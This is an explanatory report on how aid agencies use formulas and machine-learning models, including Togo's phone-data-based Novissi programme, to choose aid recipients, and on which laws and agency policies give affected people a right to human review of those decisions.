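# Human review of AI decisions about who receives humanitarian aid

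## How aid agencies choose who gets help, and where a person can step in

Humanitarian agencies and governments rarely have enough money for everyone who needs help, so somebody has to decide which places, households or people will get it. Aid workers call this targeting. In many programmes, a formula or machine-learning system scores each place or household, the agency sets a cut-off, and households on the qualifying side receive food, cash or shelter. Any system that produces such scores is a targeting model, whether it is a dozen survey answers added up on paper or an algorithm trained on phone records.

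Human review means that a person examines the model's output and has the authority, the information and the time to change the decision. An official who signs a list of 30,000 names in an afternoon may have the authority, but not the information or the time. Where a reviewer with all three could step in depends on how the list was made.

### Why agencies target aid

*Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (Humanitarian Action, 2025) counted 239 million people in need of humanitarian help when the UN launched its joint appeal for 2026. The UN and its partners planned to reach 135 million of them for $33 billion, giving priority to 87 million at a cost of $23 billion. Tom Fletcher, the UN's humanitarian chief, said the smaller plan rested on "excruciating life and death choices", according to Africanews' *Global humanitarian crisis worsens, UN seeks $23 Billion for 2026* (2025); the previous year's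 appeal had raised only $12 billion. By March 2026, donors had given or pledged $8.7 billion towards the $23 billion, according to Azubuike's *UN needs $14.3b more to save 87m lives facing severe global crises* (2026).

In November 2026 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, said that in 2027 it would aim to help 91 million of the 266 million people who face acute hunger, a further cut from its 2026 target of 110 million, according to The Straits Times' *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis*. "We're leaving people behind," a WFP official said in WAM's *WFP will require $12.1 billion to assist 91 million people in 2027* (2026).

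The cuts also affect the staff and data that any review would rely on. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had raised $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for 2026, and its workforce has fallen from nearly 20,000 in 2024 to just under 12,000, according to Arab News' *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 billion in 2027*. *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (Heilprin, 2026) reports that monitoring systems, needs assessments and institutional records are also at risk. So agencies have to choose recipients more strictly, with fewer people to check those choices.

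### The main methods

In most poor countries, agencies can't look up what people earn, which makes it much harder to choose who gets help. Much work there is informal or feeds the household directly, and *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) points out that governments running cash programmes rarely observe the incomes of the households they want to reach. All the common methods use something visible as a substitute for income.

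Choosing by area is the bluntest method, because everyone in a listed district qualifies. It is quick and needs no data on individuals, but it includes better-off traders along with the poorest farmers and misses poor families just outside the district. Choosing by category relies on an easily stated trait, such as age, disability or occupation. In community-based targeting, residents or local leaders nominate or rank their neighbours. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on modelling moral judgement in aid allocation, summarises research on this method as showing that it trades accuracy for legitimacy. The neighbours' rankings match measured poverty less closely, but people are more willing to accept them.

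A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from traits that are easy to observe. To build one, surveyors visit a sample of households and measure what each consumes, which can mean asking about more than 200 items. Statisticians then choose a few traits that together predict consumption, such as family size, roof material and whether the household has a motorcycle, and give each a weight. Other households answer questions about only those traits, and the weighted sum is their estimated consumption. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests. National formulas in Indonesia, Peru and Jamaica explained only 41% to 66% of the variation in the welfare measure they were built to predict.

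Two newer methods apply the same idea to existing data. A poverty map shows estimated wealth by small area. A model learns which features of satellite images correlate with wealth in places where surveyors have measured it, then estimates wealth in places no surveyor has visited. Targeting by phone metadata does the same for individuals, using records of when, where and with whom somebody used a phone, but not the content of calls or messages. A model learns from surveyed subscribers which habits of phone use correlate with poverty, then scores all the other subscribers.

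Both newer methods still need to be trained on an ordinary survey, and they carry over its flaws. Machine learning is more flexible than the older formulas and can predict poverty more accurately, but *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* reports that the gains in targeting are often modest and vary between settings.

### Two kinds of error, in an invented camp

Suppose a camp holds 50,000 households. Of these, 30,000 are in need, and the agency has just enough money to help that many. Its targeting model selects 30,000 households, but only 24,000 of them are in need.

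| | In need | Not in need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 24,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Left out | 6,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Exclusion error is the share of households in need that the targeting leaves out, here 6,000 of 30,000, or 20%. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who are not in the group the aid was for, also 6,000 of 30,000 here. The two rates match only because the number of places equals the number of households in need. With 20,000 places, a perfect model would have no inclusion error but would still leave out 10,000 households in need, a third of the total. They would be left out for lack of money, so reviewers could not fix the shortfall by correcting scores.

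Whether a 20% error rate is good depends on the alternative. A lottery for the 30,000 places would reach 18,000 of the households in need and miss 12,000, which is twice as many as this model misses.

Of the 20,000 households left out, 6,000, or three in ten, were excluded by mistake. Staff in the camp office can't tell which ones, because they have only a list of 30,000 recipients and a list of 20,000 excluded households, and neither list shows who is in need. All the places are also taken, so to restore a wrongly excluded household, the agency must either find extra money or identify one of the 6,000 recipients who are not in need and take away its place.

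### Togo's Novissi programme, step by step

In April 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdowns, the government of Togo launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi. Its later, rural phase used satellite images and phone metadata to choose recipients. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped the government build this method, and they describe and evaluate it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), the founding study of this kind of targeting.

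The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, contained nothing on wealth. It did have a voter registry, updated in late 2019, in which people had stated their home and occupation. The first phase therefore selected people by area and occupation, covering informal workers registered to vote in and around the capital, Lomé. People signed up by dialling a code on any basic phone, and about 510,000 of them received mobile money over three months, at $22.50 a month for women and $20 for men. For the next phase, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the rural poor, but occupation did little to identify them.

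The second phase began with the choice of places. Togo has 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and no recent survey could be used to rank them by wealth. The researchers used published wealth estimates for every 2.4 km by 2.4 km square of land. A model trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries had produced these estimates from satellite images. The researchers averaged the estimates within each canton, giving more weight to squares where more people live, and the programme covered the 100 cantons with the lowest averages. To check the averages, the researchers compared them with consumption in a 2018–2019 national survey and found a correlation of 0.57 (1 would be perfect agreement), though that survey was not designed to represent single cantons.

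To choose people within those cantons, the model needed examples of phone users whose poverty level was known. In September 2020, Togo's statistics institute called subscribers who appeared, from their phone records, to live in the eligible cantons. The interviews took about 40 minutes, and 35% of the numbers drawn led to a completed interview. After removing poor-quality records, the researchers had data on 8,915 people. Measuring a household's full consumption over the phone is impractical, so the survey asked about the 12 items in a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from household traits. The researchers used this estimate in place of measured consumption. The formula explained about 48% of the variation in consumption across the country, while a version built for rural areas explained 17% of the variation there.

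The researchers then turned each subscriber's records from March to September 2020 into roughly a thousand numbers, or features. Some describe how many calls and texts a person made, to how many different people, and at what hours. Others describe movement between phone masts, calls abroad, mobile data, and the size and timing of mobile-money transfers. A machine-learning algorithm searched the surveyed group for combinations of features that predicted the proxy means test, which is itself an estimate, and then gave every subscriber a score. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the test. Much of that predictive power came from location, since the features recording which prefectures (Togo's larger districts) a person calls from reached 0.35 by themselves.

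People who registered in one of the 100 cantons then qualified if the model estimated that they consumed less than $1.25 a day. Somebody estimated at $1.24 received money and somebody at $1.26 did not, although the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish the two with any confidence. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* notes that programmes usually assign transfers as if such estimates were exact.

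The government designed Novissi so that registration, eligibility decisions and payment could all happen without face-to-face contact, which was sensible in a pandemic. Applicants registered by phone with their voter ID and received the money on their phones. Aiken and colleagues describe no appeal and no review of individual cases.

### How accurate the targeting was

Aiken and colleagues tested the model by simulation. They took people whose poverty a survey had measured and used each targeting method to select the poorest 29%, the share of people in the eligible areas whom the budget could cover. They then counted how many of the truly poorest 29% each method had found. They ran the test once on the 2020 phone survey, which matches the actual rural programme, and once on the 2018–2019 national survey, as if Novissi had covered the whole country. Exclusion error and inclusion error are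 equal, as in the camp, because the group selected is the same size as the group that should be selected.

| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone metadata with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest phone spending, no machine learning | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (the first-phase rule) | 78% | 76% |
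| Farm workers (the poorest occupation) | 59% | 48% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

In the rural programme, the phone-based model missed more than half of the people it was meant to find, yet it was still the best method available. The share missed is lower in the invented camp, partly because 60% of households there get a place, so even a lottery would do fairly well.

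J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer*, a summary by a research network on anti-poverty programmes, reports the headline result that the phone-based model reduced wrongful exclusions by 4–21% compared with targeting by area. These are relative changes. Exclusion errors fell from 67% to 53% in the rural programme, a 21% reduction, and from 52% to 50% in the national simulation, a 4% reduction. The model did worse than methods that need a full register of households, with exclusion errors 9–35% higher (50%, against 46% for the asset index and 37% for the proxy means test). Togo had no such register, so this comparison was hypothetical. It also overstates the accuracy of the proxy means test, because the researchers built and tested the formula on the same survey, and in practice such formulas lose accuracy as they age.

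Two design choices affect how to interpret the 53% error rate. The first is how poverty was measured. The rural test counted people as poor if the proxy means test put them among the poorest, and the phone-based model had been trained on that same test. When the researchers replaced consumption with the proxy means test in the national simulation, every method looked more accurate, so the rural model's error against real consumption is probably higher than 53%. The second choice is the definition of need, which was based on the budget. About 76% of the people in the phone survey fell below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, so even a perfect ranking that paid 29% of people would have left out about six in ten of those below the line.

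Targeting also becomes less accurate as the model and phone records age. When the researchers used a model and records from about two years earlier, the share of selected people who were among the poorest fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly as much as the phone-based method had gained over targeting by area. The method's better results came from a model the researchers had trained weeks before using it, so an agency that still uses last year's model should not expect the same accuracy.

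They also checked whether the model treated some groups worse than others, comparing people by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They compared each person's rank in the model with the rank based on the survey, and the share of each group that the model selected with the share that was poor. They found small differences in accuracy, but the model did not systematically rank any group too low, and women were no more likely than men to lose out because of its mistakes. No method achieved exact parity, and targeting by area produced the largest gaps. J-PAL's summary concludes that the algorithm did not unfairly exclude women or any ethnic, religious or age group.

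That conclusion holds for the people the model could score. The group checks covered only heads of household in the national survey, from the 4,171 households whose phone number matched an active record. In rural Togo in 2018–2019, 71% of men and 33% of women owned a phone, so a programme could reach far fewer women than men even if its model was even-handed among phone users. Several people could register their own SIM cards through one shared handset, which must have helped some, but a person with no access to a phone could not be paid at all. Households that gave the surveyors no number were also poorer, living on $1.75 a person per day against $2.56 for the rest.

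Besides a phone, applicants needed a voter ID, which between 83% and 98% of adults had. They also had to know about the programme, and only 35–46% of eligible people tried to register. Of those who tried, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. Many people failed to meet more than one of these requirements, so multiplying the shares together would overstate the loss. The model found 61% of the poorest people who had a voter ID and completed registration, compared with 47% for the survey as a whole. Many poor families missed out for reasons other than their score, so a reviewer who looks only at scores will not find them.

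Aiken and colleagues recommended their method as a quick supplement to proxy means tests and community-based targeting, for use in crises and in places where other data are missing or old. Later work has mostly supported this recommendation. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, a 2025 paper by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues with data from Bangladesh and Togo, found proxy means tests the most accurate but estimated that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, because it costs so little per household screened. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, discusses the Togo results alongside a study of a programme for ultra-poor households, in which phone data did nearly as well as survey measures and combining the two did better than using either alone.

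### Where a person can step in

Novissi's rural phase went from satellite image to payment without anyone reviewing individual cases, or at least its evaluators mention no such review. A person could have stepped in at five points, which differ a good deal in what that person could see and change.

The earliest point at which a person can step in is the approval of the model. Before any household has a score, someone decides what counts as poor, which data the model may use, where the cut-off lies and whether people without phones can enter the programme another way. These decisions affect more households than any later one. The government of Togo itself set the number of cantons at 100, to favour the poorest villages without concentrating on a few regions, and this left out the other 297. A poor family in the canton ranked 101st has no score to dispute, so only the person who approves the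 model, or who reopens that approval, can help them.

Once the model has scored everyone, and before anybody gains or loses a payment, a person can check the list for faults that affect many people at once, such as a village with no recipients or a block of households with no score. In Novissi, about 27% of registrations matched no phone activity in the months that the model covered, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or used a spare one. The model had no data to rank them by. A checker who finds such a gap can hold the list back. A checker can also override the model's output for a particular household. But with 50,000 households in the camp, nobody can look closely at each one before the first distribution.

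An appeal starts when the affected person, or someone acting for them, asks for a review. It can add facts missing from the data, such as that the husband has left, that the motorcycle in the survey belonged to a cousin, or that three families share the phone. For a single household, an appeal can be the most accurate of all the checks. Its weakness is that the household has to start it, and someone who never heard of Novissi, or who gave up after the third attempt to register, received no decision to appeal.

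The agency can also start a review without being asked. In an agency-initiated review, staff choose which households to visit, such as those just above the cut-off or those with no phone. In the camp, they would be searching 20,000 excluded households for the 6,000 excluded by mistake. If they chose at random, seven visits in ten would confirm that the model was right, so the review's value depends on how well they choose.

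An audit is a systematic test of the model's errors, data and use across the whole population. Much of what Aiken and colleagues did was an audit in this sense. They estimated that the rural model missed 53% of the people it was meant to identify, which individual appeals would not have revealed, but they could not say who most of those people were. An audit of the camp would likewise find an exclusion error of 20%, but the 6,000 households would remain excluded until somebody used the result to change the model or to send staff out to look for them.

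## Finding out which rules require human review, and whom they bind

Suppose a refugee family in Kakuma, a camp in north-west Kenya, loses its food ration because a targeting model placed it just outside the cut-off. Whether anyone must review the case depends on who used the model. A French charity would have to answer to data protection authorities in both France and Kenya, and a Kenyan ministry to Kenya's regulator and courts. A UN agency could use the same model without answering to any outside body, because national courts and regulators have no power over it unless it agrees.

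Laws that contain a right to human review cover only part of humanitarian aid. The gap is large because UN agencies run much of the world's food aid and refugee registration. Where these laws don't apply, families depend on promises the agencies have made.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Many other countries have copied this right. Losing a food ration should count as a similarly significant effect, even where no law entitles the family to the ration. The article doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so it covers a proxy means test that a computer adds up and applies as well as a model trained on phone metadata.

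There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents, though consent means little when the person needs the food. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards, which Article 22 does not list.

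The GDPR does not require a person to review every decision. If a person takes a real part in each one, Article 22 does not apply, and neither do its rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. An aid organisation can comply by involving a person before it decides, or by automating under an exception and offering review afterwards. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities said that the person involved cannot merely sign the model's list, but must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

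National data protection authorities enforce the article. They can order an organisation to change its practice and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue for compensation, or have a non-profit organisation complain for them. They do not have to be EU citizens or live in the EU, so a family in Kakuma could in principle complain to the French authority about a French charity.

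Article 22 protects individuals against decisions about them, which leaves an important gap for aid because poverty maps rank places. A poor family in one of the Togolese cantons that Novissi left out would probably have had no claim under a law like this one, because the government hadn't made a decision about any named person there.

### When a score counts as the decision

In many programmes, a contractor or data team produces the scores and programme staff approve the list, so each can claim that the other made the decision. The EU Court of Justice dealt with the same problem in consumer credit in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

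SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain it. The company argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. In this case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The judges reasoned that otherwise the person would have no remedy, because the lender could not explain the score and the scoring company would not have to.

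The parallel with aid is close, though no aid case has reached the Court. A contractor that scores 50,000 households for a charity may be making the decisions itself if the charity's staff nearly always follow the scores. The Court set no percentage for what counts as relying "strongly" on a score, so the threshold remains open. An organisation that wants to show that its staff make the decisions would benefit from counting how often they override the model. It would struggle to show this if they approved 50,000 results and changed none.

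The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. This helps people who never appeal, because a regulator can act without a complaint from them.

### What the organisation has to explain

To contest a decision, a person needs to know what produced it. The Court addressed this in February 2025 in Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her finances too weak. She asked for the logic behind the result.

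The Court ruled that she could require the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The company could not meet this duty by handing over the algorithm, which few people could understand, or by describing every computing step in detail. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

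An organisation that uses a proxy means test can meet this standard fairly easily. It can tell a rejected family that their motorcycle and metal roof raised their estimated consumption, and that they would have qualified without the motorcycle. The family can then point out any fact that is wrong. The standard is much harder to meet with a model like Novissi's, which relied heavily on the districts a person called. "You would have qualified if you had called other districts" may be a true explanation, but it gives the family nothing to dispute and shows other applicants how to game the model.

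### Article 22 in 2026

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, but the article had not changed by late November 2026. The Commission wanted to clarify that organisations may take fully automated decisions when certain conditions hold. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The conditions would look much the same, but the article would start from permission rather than prohibition, and it is less clear that a regulator could still treat automation without safeguards as unlawful in itself.

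The member states have resisted this part. In its compromise text of May 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) again described a right not to be subject to such decisions. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reads this as preserving the prohibition the Court found in SCHUFA. He criticizes Europe's privacy regulators and regrets much of the Council's text, so he has no obvious motive to overstate how much of the old rule survives.

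One of the Commission's ideas survived in a recital, which guides interpretation but does not bind as an article does. Under it, an organisation could call full automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The recital would also have organisations choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods. A charity could therefore struggle to justify using phone metadata to identify poor households if a short questionnaire worked equally well.

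The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's summary. Even if the article's wording stays the same, how it applies in practice could change, because the May text would have the EU's joint board of data protection authorities write guidelines on Article 22 decisions, as Barczentewicz notes. Anyone designing a system now has to follow the existing article.

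### The EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and imposes duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses, which include AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services. A European government's use of machine learning to choose who gets emergency housing would fall into this category.

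Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, the company or body that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it properly. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

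Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must cover who the system may harm, how people will oversee it and how those affected can complain. Under Article 86, a person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article gives no right to a new decision.

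These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Its AI part is already in force, according to Clubic's *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent*, a November 2026 interview with EDRi. The Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027, as Barczentewicz reports, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 27 are among the postponed provisions. The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so people can't count on it before December 2027.

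Even then, the Act may apply to little humanitarian work. A charity established in the EU can be a deployer when it works abroad, but food aid that it distributes in Chad on its own behalf is hardly a benefit provided on behalf of a public authority. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some simple statistical methods from the definition of an AI system, and a proxy means test with fixed weights may well be one of them. This older and more widespread kind of targeting model could therefore fall outside the AI Act but remain subject to the GDPR.

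### The British and Kenyan versions

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which largely reverse the default. Organisations may now take significant decisions by fully automated means on most legal grounds, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. It could apply to much aid, because agencies often give priority to people who are ill or disabled.

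The new law also defines a fully automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers define that phrase by regulation. Many large aid charities have their headquarters in Britain, so a minister's definition could determine whether a family in Kenya or Yemen can demand a review. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, enforces these rules and can fine organisations up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher.

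Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 follows the European model. Section 35 contains the same right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with similar exceptions. But it also requires an organisation that takes such a decision to notify the person in writing as soon as is reasonably practicable. This would help people in a camp, because under the GDPR a family might never learn that there was a decision to contest. Once notified, the person can ask the organisation to reconsider or to take a new decision that is not fully automated, and the organisation must reply in writing with the outcome.

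The Kenyan Act applies to organisations established in Kenya and to foreign ones that process data about people there, of any nationality. The Data Commissioner has 90 days to investigate and conclude a complaint. Fines are modest, at most 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower, but the Commissioner can also order an organisation to put things right. For a family in Kakuma, the Commissioner is the nearest regulator and perhaps the most useful one, as long as it can enforce the Act against the organisation they are complaining about.

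### Why these laws stop short of UN agencies

Location only partly explains whom the GDPR binds. The regulation covers organisations established in the EU wherever they process data, and WFP has its headquarters in Rome. If only location mattered, the GDPR could apply to WFP's work in every country where it operates.

Immunity keeps WFP out of regulators' reach. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives its immunity. The Convention also makes the UN's archives and documents inviolable, so a regulator can't demand the model or the family's record. Both protections cover WFP and UNHCR. The EU's data protection authorities accept that the GDPR does not override such immunities, and Kenya recognises them in its own law.

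Refugees have reason to want this immunity. In *Utilising AI and Emerging Technologies in Humanitarian Operations*, a paper giving his own views in a UNHCR research series, Gilbert (2025) lists what people may have to disclose when they register: their religion, their sexual orientation, whether they were in a rebel movement, and who tortured or raped them. A government that could subpoena those files might be the one they fled, or one of its allies. But the immunity also blocks claims by refugees.

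The 1946 Convention obliges the UN to provide appropriate ways of settling disputes "of a private law character", but in practice the UN decides for itself which disputes qualify. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, causing thousands of deaths, the UN refused to receive the victims' claims. The victims sued in New York and argued that the UN had lost its immunity by offering them no alternative. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), a US appeals court rejected that argument, holding that immunity does not depend on whether the UN provides another remedy. Courts are therefore unlikely to hear a claim against the UN over a disputed ration list.

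Gilbert argues that UN agencies still have legal duties. The UN Charter commits the organisation to promote human rights without discrimination. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights specifies those rights, and a 2012 General Assembly declaration recognises that the rule of law applies to international organisations, including the UN. He concludes that these standards, together with the humanitarian principles, limit how agencies may use machine learning. This is a good argument about what an agency ought to do, but it does not give the family a court or regulator to hear its case.

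The GDPR has some indirect influence on UN agencies. A charity or phone company established in the EU that sends personal data to a UN agency must comply with the GDPR's rules on transfers to international organisations, and it can use the data-sharing agreement to ask for human review. But it may have little bargaining power with a large UN agency that funds or authorises its work.

### One family and four organisations

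On paper, the family in Kakuma has its best claim against the French charity. The GDPR applies because the charity's head office is in France, and the Kenyan Act applies because the charity works in Kenya. The family could ask for a written notice, an explanation and reconsideration by a person, then complain in either country without hiring a lawyer. The claim is weaker if the charity only hands out food from a list that a UN agency drew up. The charity can then reply, perhaps correctly, that it didn't make the decision. The UN agency that did make it has immunity.

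A Kenyan ministry running its own relief scheme would be bound by both the Kenyan Act and ordinary administrative law. Kenya's constitution entitles people to fair administrative action and to written reasons when an official decision harms their rights, and the courts can set such a decision aside. These protections apply even when officials make part of the decision about an individual, a case section 35 does not cover. However, the government can pass a law that authorises automated decisions and sets its own safeguards.

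A government that is party to an armed conflict also has duties under international humanitarian law, including a duty not to discriminate between civilians when it provides relief. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, start from the premise that responsibility for carrying out these duties lies with people acting for the state and never with a machine. In one of their examples, a face-matching system at a distribution point labels each person a match, a non-match or uncertain, and an official reviews the result. They ask whether a non-match would only prompt a further check or would in practice become the reason for refusing food. The paper gives governments questions to consider but leaves the conclusions open. A family refused aid could seldom enforce this body of law itself.

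The contractor that built the model does not normally share the UN's immunity, and the reasoning in SCHUFA could make it the decision-maker if its client follows the scores closely. A contractor based in Germany or Kenya would then owe the family an explanation and, where Article 22 or section 35 applies, human intervention. But if it scored the family for a UN agency, it may be unable to release the records, because the 1946 Convention protects UN assets "by whomsoever held". The contractor also has no food to distribute, so the family could win its argument with the contractor and still be off the list.

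The family can challenge the UN agency's decision only through whatever complaint channel the agency provides. The agency might well run a better appeal than the charity or the ministry, but if it doesn't, nobody outside the agency can make it reopen the case.

A single programme may involve all four organisations. UNHCR might register the family, a contractor score it, WFP pay for the food and a charity distribute the food in a camp that the government oversees. Anyone judging such a programme should read the agreements between the organisations before reading any law, and look for which organisation made the decision and which can reverse it.

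### What the agencies have promised

UN organisations adopted common principles on personal data in 2018. Under these principles, they should process data fairly, accurately and for a stated purpose, and, where possible, tell people how to request access or correction. Correction helps a family whose size the database records wrongly, but if the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from correct facts, the principles give the family no right to have a person review the decision.

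The UN system's 2022 principles on the ethical use of AI go further and call for human oversight, including the ability to override a system's decision. As a rule, organisations must not hand over to AI systems any decisions about life and death or about people's fundamental rights. They should also tell people when AI informs a decision about their benefits or services. Cutting off food rations the way Novissi selected recipients, with no review of individual cases, would be hard for a UN agency to reconcile with these principles. But the principles apply to "AI systems", so an agency could argue that they don't cover its proxy means test because it is only a formula. They also create no body to which a family could complain about a breach.

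UNHCR and WFP have turned the common principles into their own policies. Under UNHCR's data protection policy, people can ask to see, correct or delete their data and can object to its use. WFP's 2016 guide to data protection sets similar standards, including participation and accountability. The agencies' internal AI policies add to what staff must consider, but an excluded family cannot enforce those either. Data complaints go to staff at the agency that made the decision. Objecting to the use of one's data can also backfire, because the agency may be unable to register the family without it.

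The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is neither a UN agency nor an ordinary charity, and agreements with many states give it immunities. Its 2024 AI policy takes a human-centred approach, in keeping with its humanitarian principles. The ICRC also has its own data protection rules, supervised by an independent commission that can take up individual complaints. The ICRC set up the commission and can change its rules, so this is still self-regulation, though complaints go to a body separate from the staff who made the decision.

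The Core Humanitarian Standard is a shared code for charities. Groups of aid organisations maintain it, and the current version dates from 2024. One of its nine commitments is that people can safely report concerns and complaints and get them addressed. The standard covers targeting by any method, so it applies whether or not the method counts as AI. Organisations adopt it voluntarily, and some pay an independent body to audit them against it. An organisation that ignores complaints can lose its certificate, and could then lose donors. But an auditor only checks whether the complaint system works, and does not decide whether a particular family should receive food.

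### The SAFE AI framework

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in May 2026, is the most detailed set of commitments written for this field. It was written for CDAC Network, an alliance concerned with information in crises, together with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. The UK government paid for it. The framework is based on the principle that people have a right to know when automation shapes decisions about them, to understand how, and to contest those decisions. Under the framework, communities hold this right as well as individuals, which could help the residents of a canton that a poverty map ranked too low.

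How much an organisation must do depends on the use. Tier 1 covers internal and easily reversible uses, such as summarising notes. Tier 2 covers systems that influence targeting while people still oversee the choices. Tier 3 covers systems that directly affect access to assistance, or that run automatically at scale. When in doubt, the organisation should apply the higher tier. Novissi's rural phase would clearly have belonged in tier 3. A system whose lists staff sign without reading also belongs there, if it is judged by what happens in practice rather than by the procedure manual, but an organisation that assigns its own tier has an incentive to choose tier 2.

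In tier 3, the organisation must complete a full impact assessment and technical checks, involve affected communities in the design, and will probably need independent specialists. It records its choices in a "Transparency Card", which names the person responsible and sets out how people can seek redress. For tiers 2 and 3, it also needs an incident plan before launch that covers when to pause the system and how to inform anyone the system has harmed. McElhinney and colleagues also ask organisations to include a right to audit in supplier contracts, and to reassess the tier whenever the model, its data or the setting changes.

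The framework is not legally binding and confers no certificate. Its standards come from outside the organisation and its records follow a form that an auditor could inspect, but the independent audit is part of a second phase, which was still awaiting investment. The UK officials who wrote the foreword concede that "independent assurance is what will make it enforceable".

Until then, donors are the most likely enforcers. The foreword urges them to align their expectations with the framework, and a government that pays for a food programme can make its grant conditional on a working review. A UN agency's immunity does not prevent this, because the agency has agreed to the condition in return for the money. McElhinney and colleagues warn, however, that pooled funds and grants that pass through several organisations are the furthest removed from such conditions, even though they are the closest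 to affected communities.

### The rules side by side

| Instrument | Duty that bears on human review | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | No fully automated significant decisions without an exception; human intervention and contest under the contract and consent exceptions; explanation on request | Organisations established in the EU, wherever they work, and some others that deal with people in the EU | Data protection authorities and courts |
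| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 27 and 86 (main duties from 2 December 2027) | Systems that people can oversee and override; rights assessment; explanation | Providers and users of high-risk AI, including AI for public benefits | National market surveillance authorities |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Information, representations, human intervention and contest | Organisations established in the UK, and some others that deal with people there | Information Commissioner's Office and courts |
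| Kenya's Data Protection Act, section 35 | Written notice; reconsideration or a new decision on request | Organisations in Kenya, and foreign ones that process data about people there | Data Commissioner and courts |
| International humanitarian law | Relief without discrimination | Parties to an armed conflict | Mainly other states; seldom the person refused |
| UN personal data principles, 2018 | Fair and accurate processing; access and correction where possible | UN organisations | Each organisation itself |
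| UN principles on ethical AI, 2022 | Human oversight and the ability to override | UN organisations | Each organisation itself |
| UNHCR and WFP data and AI policies | Access, correction and objection; internal checks on AI | Agency staff, and partners by contract | The agency itself |
| ICRC data rules and AI policy | Data rights; human-centred use of AI | The ICRC | The ICRC, with an independent commission for data |
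| Core Humanitarian Standard, 2024 | A safe complaint system that leads to a response | Organisations that adopt it | Independent auditors, where the organisation uses them; donors |
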